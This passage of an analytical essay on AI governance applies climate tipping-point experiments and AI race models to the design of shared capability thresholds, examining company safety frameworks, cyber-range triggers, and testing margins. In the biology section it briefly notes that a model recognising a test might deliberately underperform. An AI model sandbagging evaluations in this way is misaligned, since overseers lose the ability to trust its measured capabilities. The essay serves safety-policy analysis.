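A warning may also show that the threshold is closer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, tested this in a larger experiment with 750 people in groups of five. Each group had 200 tokens in total. The table shows how many groups contributed at least the average required amount.

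| What players knew about the required total | Average required | Groups that contributed at least that much |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 50 to 150 | 100 | 80% |
| 150 | 150 | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | 150 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then a warning that it was 135 to 165 | 150 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then a warning that it was 145 to 155 | 150 | 36% |

Uncertainty about the required total significantly reduced contributions only at the higher of the two totals, which was three-quarters of what people had. Even when groups knew that total exactly, more than a third failed to reach it. A known threshold is therefore less effective when meeting it takes such a large share of people's resources.

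Precise information can arrive too late to make up for earlier choices. The warnings made groups contribute much more in the second half, but these groups still did not reach the new total significantly more often than groups that had faced the range from 100 to 200 from the start.

### Why a sharp line in an unknown place looks smooth

People who don't know where a danger line is have to act on expected risk. In the treatment where the line lay between 100 and 200 chips, the true loss dropped from €15 to nothing at the line. But the expected loss fell steadily by €0.15 per chip, from €15 at 100 chips to zero at 200. Barrett shows in his model that uncertainty about the line's location removes the break in the curve, which brings back the prisoners' dilemma.

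The same arithmetic works in the other direction. Suppose the loss really does grow gradually, from zero to €15 over a stretch of ten chips, and everyone knows where that stretch is. Each chip in it saves €1.50, exactly as it does when a sharp line lies somewhere in a ten-chip range. A player who cares only about average winnings has the same incentive in both cases. The condition for restraint to enforce itself is then:

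fall in expected loss per unit of restraint ≥ c − b

Cooperation therefore doesn't require a real jump in risk. A steep rise, such as the one that chained steps produce, can support cooperation if the parties know where it begins, while even a perfectly sharp critical value cannot if they know only roughly where it is. Cooperation depends on how steeply expected risk rises with the variable that the parties have agreed to limit. Whether capability grows smoothly over time doesn't enter the formula, though the speed of growth affects how long people have to find where risk rises sharply.

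This step is an inference from the mathematics and the climate experiments, none of which involved AI. It also assumes that people treat sudden and gradual risks alike. Real governments might fear a sudden jump in risk at an unknown point more than a known, gradual increase with the same expected loss.

As an example of this condition, suppose two AI companies agree to limit their models' scores on a capability index. Each extra point is worth $2 billion to a company, after subtracting any direct benefit of holding back, and crossing the danger line would cost each company $20 billion. The agreement can be self-enforcing if the companies know the line's location to within a range of 10 points. The record on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so 10 points is about nine months of progress. If each point were worth $4 billion, the range could be no wider than 5 points, or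 about four months of progress.

An exact number in the agreement wouldn't narrow this range, because the number might be far from the point of real danger. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the underlying risk.

### How AI differs from the chip game

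In the chip game, other players can make up for someone who contributes too little. A third of the students who knew where the line was said they had chosen their contribution mainly to cover possible gaps. But an AI developer that stays below a danger line can't compensate for a rival that crosses it. The harm depends on the most capable system anyone builds, so one developer can cause it alone.

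Developers can still have reason to stay below a known line in this situation. If every rival is below it, a developer that crosses gains a little and loses D. But if one rival has already crossed and caused the full loss, the others can't prevent any of it by stopping. There are again two stable outcomes, but the safe one now requires every developer to stay below the line. If each independently has a 95 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is about 90 percent with two developers and 60 percent with ten. The safe outcome is therefore more likely when there are few developers at the frontier.

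The losses from restraint are also harder to predict than the price of a chip. A company that holds back may lose customers to its rivals, and a government may fear falling behind militarily. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing overstate the benefit of winning, because it is not obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. In the example above, halving the value of each point would double the range of uncertainty that an agreement could survive.

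A company also counts only the losses it expects to bear itself. If crossing the line would cost society $500 billion but the company only $20 billion, the company bases its decision on the $20 billion. Making developers liable for more of the harm raises D, which changes the tolerable range in the same way as shrinking the prize.

### When the size of the catastrophe matters

Published models of AI races differ on whether a worse catastrophe would make anyone stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In this model, states that race accept a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

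In a simplified version, winning safely is worth 1 to a state, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. If both race or both pause, they are equally likely to win. If only one races, it wins 80 percent of the time. If the winner raced, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent.

| This state | Its rival | Expected payoff to this state |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.5 |
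| Races | Pauses | 0.68 − 0.12C |
| Pauses | Races | 0.2 − 0.12C |
| Races | Races | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when C is above 1.5. If its rival races, pausing is better only when C is above 7.5. Between these values, each state does best by copying the other, so they face the same coordination problem as players who know where the danger line is. Both states race when C is below 1.5, and both pause when it is above 7.5.

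Roussel and colleagues find these three patterns and a fourth, in which the leading state pauses but the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. They also find that moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, since neither state can be sure of winning. Uncertainty about where the danger lies, by contrast, makes pausing less attractive.

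Tan (2025) reaches a much bleaker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In a winner-take-all race, both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to go first. The table shows how this could happen if, once the rival races, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent whatever this state does. Pausing is then worth 0.2 − 0.15C and racing 0.425 − 0.15C, so racing is better for every value of C.

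The disagreement is mostly about whether one side's restraint still reduces the danger. Tan assumes the race is already under way and the opponent will keep accelerating. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Similarly, the last chip in Barrett and Dannenberg's game prevents the loss only if the other players have already bought enough.

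As remedies, Tan proposes making developers privately liable for harm or having the winner share the prize, both of which break the symmetry. He also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. OpenAI's pause in some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in is modest evidence against a strict version of that prediction, but pausing for a few weeks was a much smaller sacrifice than losing a winner-takes-all race would be.

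### Pacing and hidden progress

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the model closest to a danger line for AI. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research and institutions improve at a fixed, slower speed. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any time. The firms can race, or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

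In the simplest case, the yearly risk of disaster jumps to a fixed rate above the line. The outcome depends on two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the top racing speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own racing raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's racing lowers them. If g is one half, α is 20 percent a year and β is 10 percent a year, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent a year.

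- If the risk is below 5 percent a year, the firms cannot sustain pacing.
- From 5 to 10 percent, both pacing and racing are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 10 percent, pacing is still stable but permanent racing is not.

The risk therefore has to jump substantially at a danger line before any firm holds back. In this example, a jump from zero to a 4 percent yearly chance of disaster would not be enough, partly because the firms count only their own lost profits. Faster safety progress would lower the cutoffs, because firms would give up less by pacing. If safety advanced at 80 percent of racing speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 4 percent.

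Fudenberg and Koh also consider a risk that starts at zero on the line and grows steadily above it. Pacing is still possible if the slope is steep enough. This agrees with the inference that cooperation needs risk to rise steeply but not to jump, though the result is theoretical and not an observation of real firms.

Pacing is harder to sustain when each firm sees its rival's progress only once the rival releases a model, because a firm that secretly races can build a lead before anyone responds and keep it afterwards. With the growth rates above, a discount rate of 30 percent a year and a fixed risk of 6 percent a year, firms still have reason to pace if this delay is no longer than about ten months. At a risk of 9 percent, the limit is about six years. Above the upper cutoff, they have reason to pace however long the delay is.

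Firms could shorten the delay by letting outsiders see their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using evaluators who work inside the company, as METR's have done. Hidden choices mattered less in the chip game. Students bought their chips without seeing what the others were buying, and most groups with a known line still succeeded. No student could use the secrecy to get permanently ahead.

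Both firms in this model always know where the safety level is, so the model doesn't cover cases where they disagree about it or neither knows. A laboratory game about AI development in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) doesn't cover these cases either, because its risk falls only on the winner and there is no shared danger line. The claim that uncertainty about the line's location would weaken an agreement among AI developers therefore combines a theory of AI races with experiments about climate change. The same reasoning applies to AI developers if they weigh expected losses against private gains, but it is unknown how wide a range of possible locations they could tolerate.

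## Choosing what a shared threshold should measure

Rivals that want to respect a shared threshold must first decide whether it limits what an AI can do, the harm they expect from it, or how fast AI is improving. Expected harm is closest to what people care about, but capability is much easier to test. The rate of progress mainly indicates how long people have to prepare.

### From risk limits to capability thresholds

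Safety-critical industries often start with a risk limit. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to set such limits, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds.

Koessler and colleagues favor starting with risk partly because a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to persuade itself that whatever risk its newest model poses is acceptable. It can also spend its safety budget more consistently and avoid committing too early to particular safeguards. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that must stay below a limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Someone also has to weigh harms against benefits, and Koessler and colleagues consider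 regulators the most legitimate judges of that. They therefore want risk limits to inform decisions without dictating them.

Suppose a government will accept $50 million a year of added harm from one kind of attack, and each successful attack causes $1 million of damage. If AI adds 1,000 attempts a year, the limit allows a success rate of 5 percent, so the capability threshold should be set at the test score where attackers would succeed that often. If AI might add anywhere from 200 to 5,000 attempts, the permitted rate ranges from 25 percent down to 1 percent.

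A steep risk curve makes this uncertainty less damaging. In a simple 32-step attack, success rates of 1 and 25 percent correspond to error rates per step of about 13 and 4 percent. If errors halve every four months, as assumed earlier, AI moves from the lower success rate to the higher one in about seven months. A 25-fold disagreement about the number of attacks therefore amounts to about seven months of progress. Where success rises slowly with capability, the same disagreement could amount to years.

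### Thresholds in company frameworks

The leading companies base their thresholds on different things. The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, using the OpenAI and Google DeepMind wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce.

| Framework | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|
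| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | Models that can replace all its researchers, or progress at double the earlier rate because of AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Two levels, High and Critical, defined by what a model can do | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help to attackers to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

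Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is close to a risk threshold because it depends on expected harm, while OpenAI's are capability thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and Critical if, for example, it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model could therefore reach High without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

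These differences mattered in April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a programme for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's 32-step range, but no rule in Anthropic's policy applied to the model's cyber ability.

The burden of proof for a threshold matters as much as its wording. On August 7, OpenAI concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level in Astra, but it immediately paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI confirmed 25 days later, in *Path to Astra*, that the model had reached that level. If it had waited for confirmation, the paused work could have continued for those 25 days.

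Some rules still rely on computing power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act, relies on compute thresholds set by law. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to find models that need closer examination.

### One completed attack in n runs

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum cyber threshold that all companies would share, though any company could set a stricter one. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's completion rate on the 32-step range was distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the rate was above zero. Before starting, testers would fix the supporting software, the number of runs and a budget of 100 million tokens.

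Anterola and colleagues add the confidence interval so that the result won't depend on one lucky run, but it has no such effect. For a single success in n runs, the lower end of a 95 percent interval is the rate p at which one or more successes would occur 2.5 percent of the time:

1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

This is 0.25 percent for ten runs and 0.025 percent for 100. It is above zero for every n, because a model that has succeeded once cannot have a success rate of zero. The rule therefore requires only one success in n runs, and the chance of triggering it depends heavily on n.

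| True success rate | Triggered in 10 runs | Triggered in 50 runs | Triggered in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Anterola and colleagues prefer this rule to one with a specific limit, such as a 5 percent success rate, because somebody would have to defend the number. But choosing n, the number of runs, effectively sets a limit too. With ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 6.7 percent has an even chance of triggering the rule, and with 100 runs that rate falls to 0.7 percent. Anterola and colleagues do not propose a value for n, and a company that wanted to avoid the trigger would prefer a small one.

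Another option is to require safeguards unless tests show that the success rate is below 5 percent. By the standard used earlier, that takes 72 failures in a row, so ten would no longer be enough. At $85 a run, the 72 runs would cost about $6,100. The drawback is that a model with a true success rate of only 1 percent would succeed at least once in those runs about half the time, and so would still require safeguards.

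A fixed token budget makes companies' results comparable, but attackers can spend more. Anterola and colleagues found that success on the range rises with the number of tokens, with no sign of a plateau. A model that never succeeds with 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion, at perhaps $850 a run, which is very little to a criminal who expects a large ransom.

The rule's main advantage is that rivals can check whether a model has completed the attack under the agreed conditions. Under the rule, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to respond in April. Anterola and colleagues say their case for the threshold would stand even if their estimates of harm changed.

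However, that also means harm may not change much at the line. In their illustrative figures, raising completions from none to six in ten increases the yearly harm from a public model by only about a third. A company's selfish reason to hold back depends on how steeply expected harm rises, so it would lose little by crossing this line. The line therefore works better as a signal to add safeguards than as a place to stop, because an unnecessary halt is much more burdensome than an unnecessary safeguard.

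The leading models have now passed this level, so the rule matters mainly for companies that are catching up and for open-weight models. Anterola and colleagues also want separate, higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws and for breaking into well-defended networks. They note that one system of AI agents had already found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. That would meet the threshold for finding flaws, but it does not show that the agents could carry out a whole attack.

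### The pace of AI research

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger based on the rate of progress, because they think it isn't yet feasible to model how automated research would lead to particular harms. Companies would have to respond if a model made AI progress at least five times faster than the trend and this lasted at least three months.

They chose these numbers to fit the companies' existing thresholds. Five times the normal pace for three months gives one extra year of progress, and so does twice the normal pace for a full year:

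(5 − 1) × 3/12 = (2 − 1) × 1 = 1

A burst of progress differs from a lasting acceleration. Three years at twice the trend would add three extra years' worth of progress without reaching the fivefold trigger. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is far below fivefold and too uncertain to show whether the pace has doubled.

A company could also avoid the trigger by delaying a release. If a gain made in three months was just enough to reach the trigger, holding the model for another three months would halve the measured rate. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may have to check models before release.

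The baseline must also stay fixed. If the pace of progress doubled every year and companies compared each year only with the one before, the ratio would stay at 2 no matter how fast AI was advancing.

Anthropic revised its rule in April and again in July 2026, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The pace of progress must now be double both the pace the company would expect without major help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. If AI made research much faster but other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall pace constant, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed.

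A trigger based on the rate of AI progress cannot identify the point at which AI becomes dangerous, because AI can reach that point slowly. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress is a concern whatever causes it, since it brings every other risk closer. The rate is most useful for working out how early a trigger based on capability must apply.

### How far below the danger a trigger must be

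Suppose a model passes a capability trigger just after a test. Nobody notices until the next test, and AI keeps improving while the company installs safeguards. If ability grows exponentially:

growth before protection is ready = 2^((months between tests + months to install safeguards) / doubling time in months)

AISI's latest doubling time for cyber time horizons is 4.7 months. If tests run every four months and safeguards take six months to install, the horizon can grow 4.4-fold before protection is ready. The trigger must therefore be set no higher than 23 percent of the dangerous level. If AI became dangerous once it could complete 40-hour tasks, the trigger would have to be set at about nine hours.

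| Doubling time | Time between tests | Time to install safeguards | Growth before protection | Highest safe trigger, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 months | 6 months | 2.4-fold | 42% |
| 4.7 months | 4 months | 6 months | 4.4-fold | 23% |
| 2.9 months | 4 months | 6 months | 10.9-fold | 9% |
| 4.7 months | 1 month | 6 months | 2.8-fold | 36% |
| 4.7 months | 4 months | 1 month | 2.1-fold | 48% |
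| 4.7 months | 1 month | Already installed | 1.2-fold | 86% |

A month saved on testing is worth as much as a month saved on installation, but in this example more time can be saved on installation.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its fixed sixfold buffer with a general requirement, because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It also stopped requiring a full assessment every three months, because it had found that such frequent tests left its staff too little time to improve them. It instead required one after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If the doubling time is 4.7 months and safeguards take six months to install, testing every six months instead of every three raises the necessary margin from 3.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

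A company needs a smaller margin if it stops when the trigger applies, because installation time drops out of the formula. The margin then falls to 1.8-fold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The current policy commits the company to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its leading competitors have stronger protections. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

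Measurement errors require a larger margin. If tests could understate a model's ability by a factor of two, the trigger in the main example would have to fall from 23 to 11 percent of the dangerous level. The calculation also depends on knowing the dangerous level. If that level might be anywhere from 20 to 80 hours, a cautious trigger has to be based on 20, which puts it below five hours.

The margin depends on capability growing at roughly the expected rate, not on risk rising smoothly. Harm could stay flat up to 40-hour tasks and then rise sharply, and the company would still be ready.

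### Jumps in capability and the case of biology

No fixed margin between the trigger and the danger line is enough for a true jump in capability of unknown size. Suppose the best model can do eight-hour tasks at one test and its successor can do 50-hour tasks at the next. The new model passes the nine-hour trigger and the 40-hour danger line at the same time. To allow for a threefold jump on top of ordinary growth, the company would need a 13-fold margin, and for a tenfold jump it would need a 44-fold margin.

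The better protection is to install safeguards before anyone knows what a new model can do. A company could apply stricter controls to every large training run and relax them only after testing. OpenAI partly follows this approach by monitoring all tool use by its stronger models during training and evaluation. However, some harmless models would have safeguards they didn't need.

Biology is particularly difficult because there is no good scale on which to set a trigger. Anterola and colleagues found no test that is hard enough for current models, accepted by several companies and broad enough to cover a whole attack. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the twofold level Anthropic had set as a warning. Opus 4.6 then appeared slightly less helpful. The published figures have no confidence intervals,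 and a model that recognises a test might deliberately do worse.

Anterola and colleagues sketch a rule that companies could use once better evidence exists. Analysts would combine experts' estimates for each stage of an attack, then respond if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a limit, such as a doubling of the chance of success. Only gains at the difficult practical stages would count. Using the 90th percentile makes the rule more cautious when experts are less certain. If their estimates varied widely, the 90th percentile could exceed a twofold limit even if the best guess was a 1.4-fold increase.

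Even the descriptions of biological thresholds have been hard to apply. In April 2026, Anthropic said that many models already gave the "significant help" described in its upper threshold, if the threshold was read literally. In May, the company rewrote it to cover AI that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance. For example, tests of planning would give no warning of a model that suddenly solved the practical step at which most attempts fail.

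### Lines that hold by convention

A threshold can be useful even if it doesn't mark a natural change in risk. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour can work even though nothing special happens to a car at that speed, if drivers know the limit and expect a penalty for breaking it. AI companies could likewise agree on a test result that requires safeguards, and abandon their own restraint if a rival ignores that requirement. Crossing the threshold would then have a definite consequence even if it added little risk.

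Suppose a company would gain $2 billion by breaking the agreement and lose $20 billion if the agreement collapsed. It has reason to comply if its rivals have a 15 percent chance of noticing, because the expected loss is $3 billion. At 5 percent, the expected loss is only $1 billion, so the company would profit from cheating. The rivals' threat to abandon the agreement must also be credible, since they may not want to restart a dangerous race.

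It is therefore more important for a line set by convention to have a test that outsiders can check than an accurate estimate of harm. Risk estimates are poorly suited to being that test. Anterola and colleagues' results, for example, are proportional to an estimate of worldwide cybercrime that is uncertain by a factor of ten, so a company close to a limit could choose whichever assumption put it on the safe side. The uncertainty matters less when the result is far from the limit. They find that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview exceeds their $1 billion reference level across the whole range.

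But if AI becomes dangerous before the agreed threshold, every company can comply and the harm will happen anyway. Conventions also weaken when companies keep changing them, because rivals cannot rely on thresholds that each company rewrites alone. Anthropic had reasons for each of its revisions in 2026, and OpenAI plans to change its framework too. No authority enforces a common minimum either. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared threshold.

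OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes shared standards that would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), one of the measures would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The first check would be of how well people can monitor the model.

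A threshold set by convention could use perplexity because it is easy to calculate. Companies would have to test their models on the same unseen text and correct for differences in how the models split it into tokens. But predicting text is even less directly related to harm than succeeding on a cyber range, so a perplexity score alone is unlikely to show where the danger begins.

OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, objects that the proposal amounts to no limits. This is fair for now, because rivals cannot coordinate on a threshold until someone specifies it.
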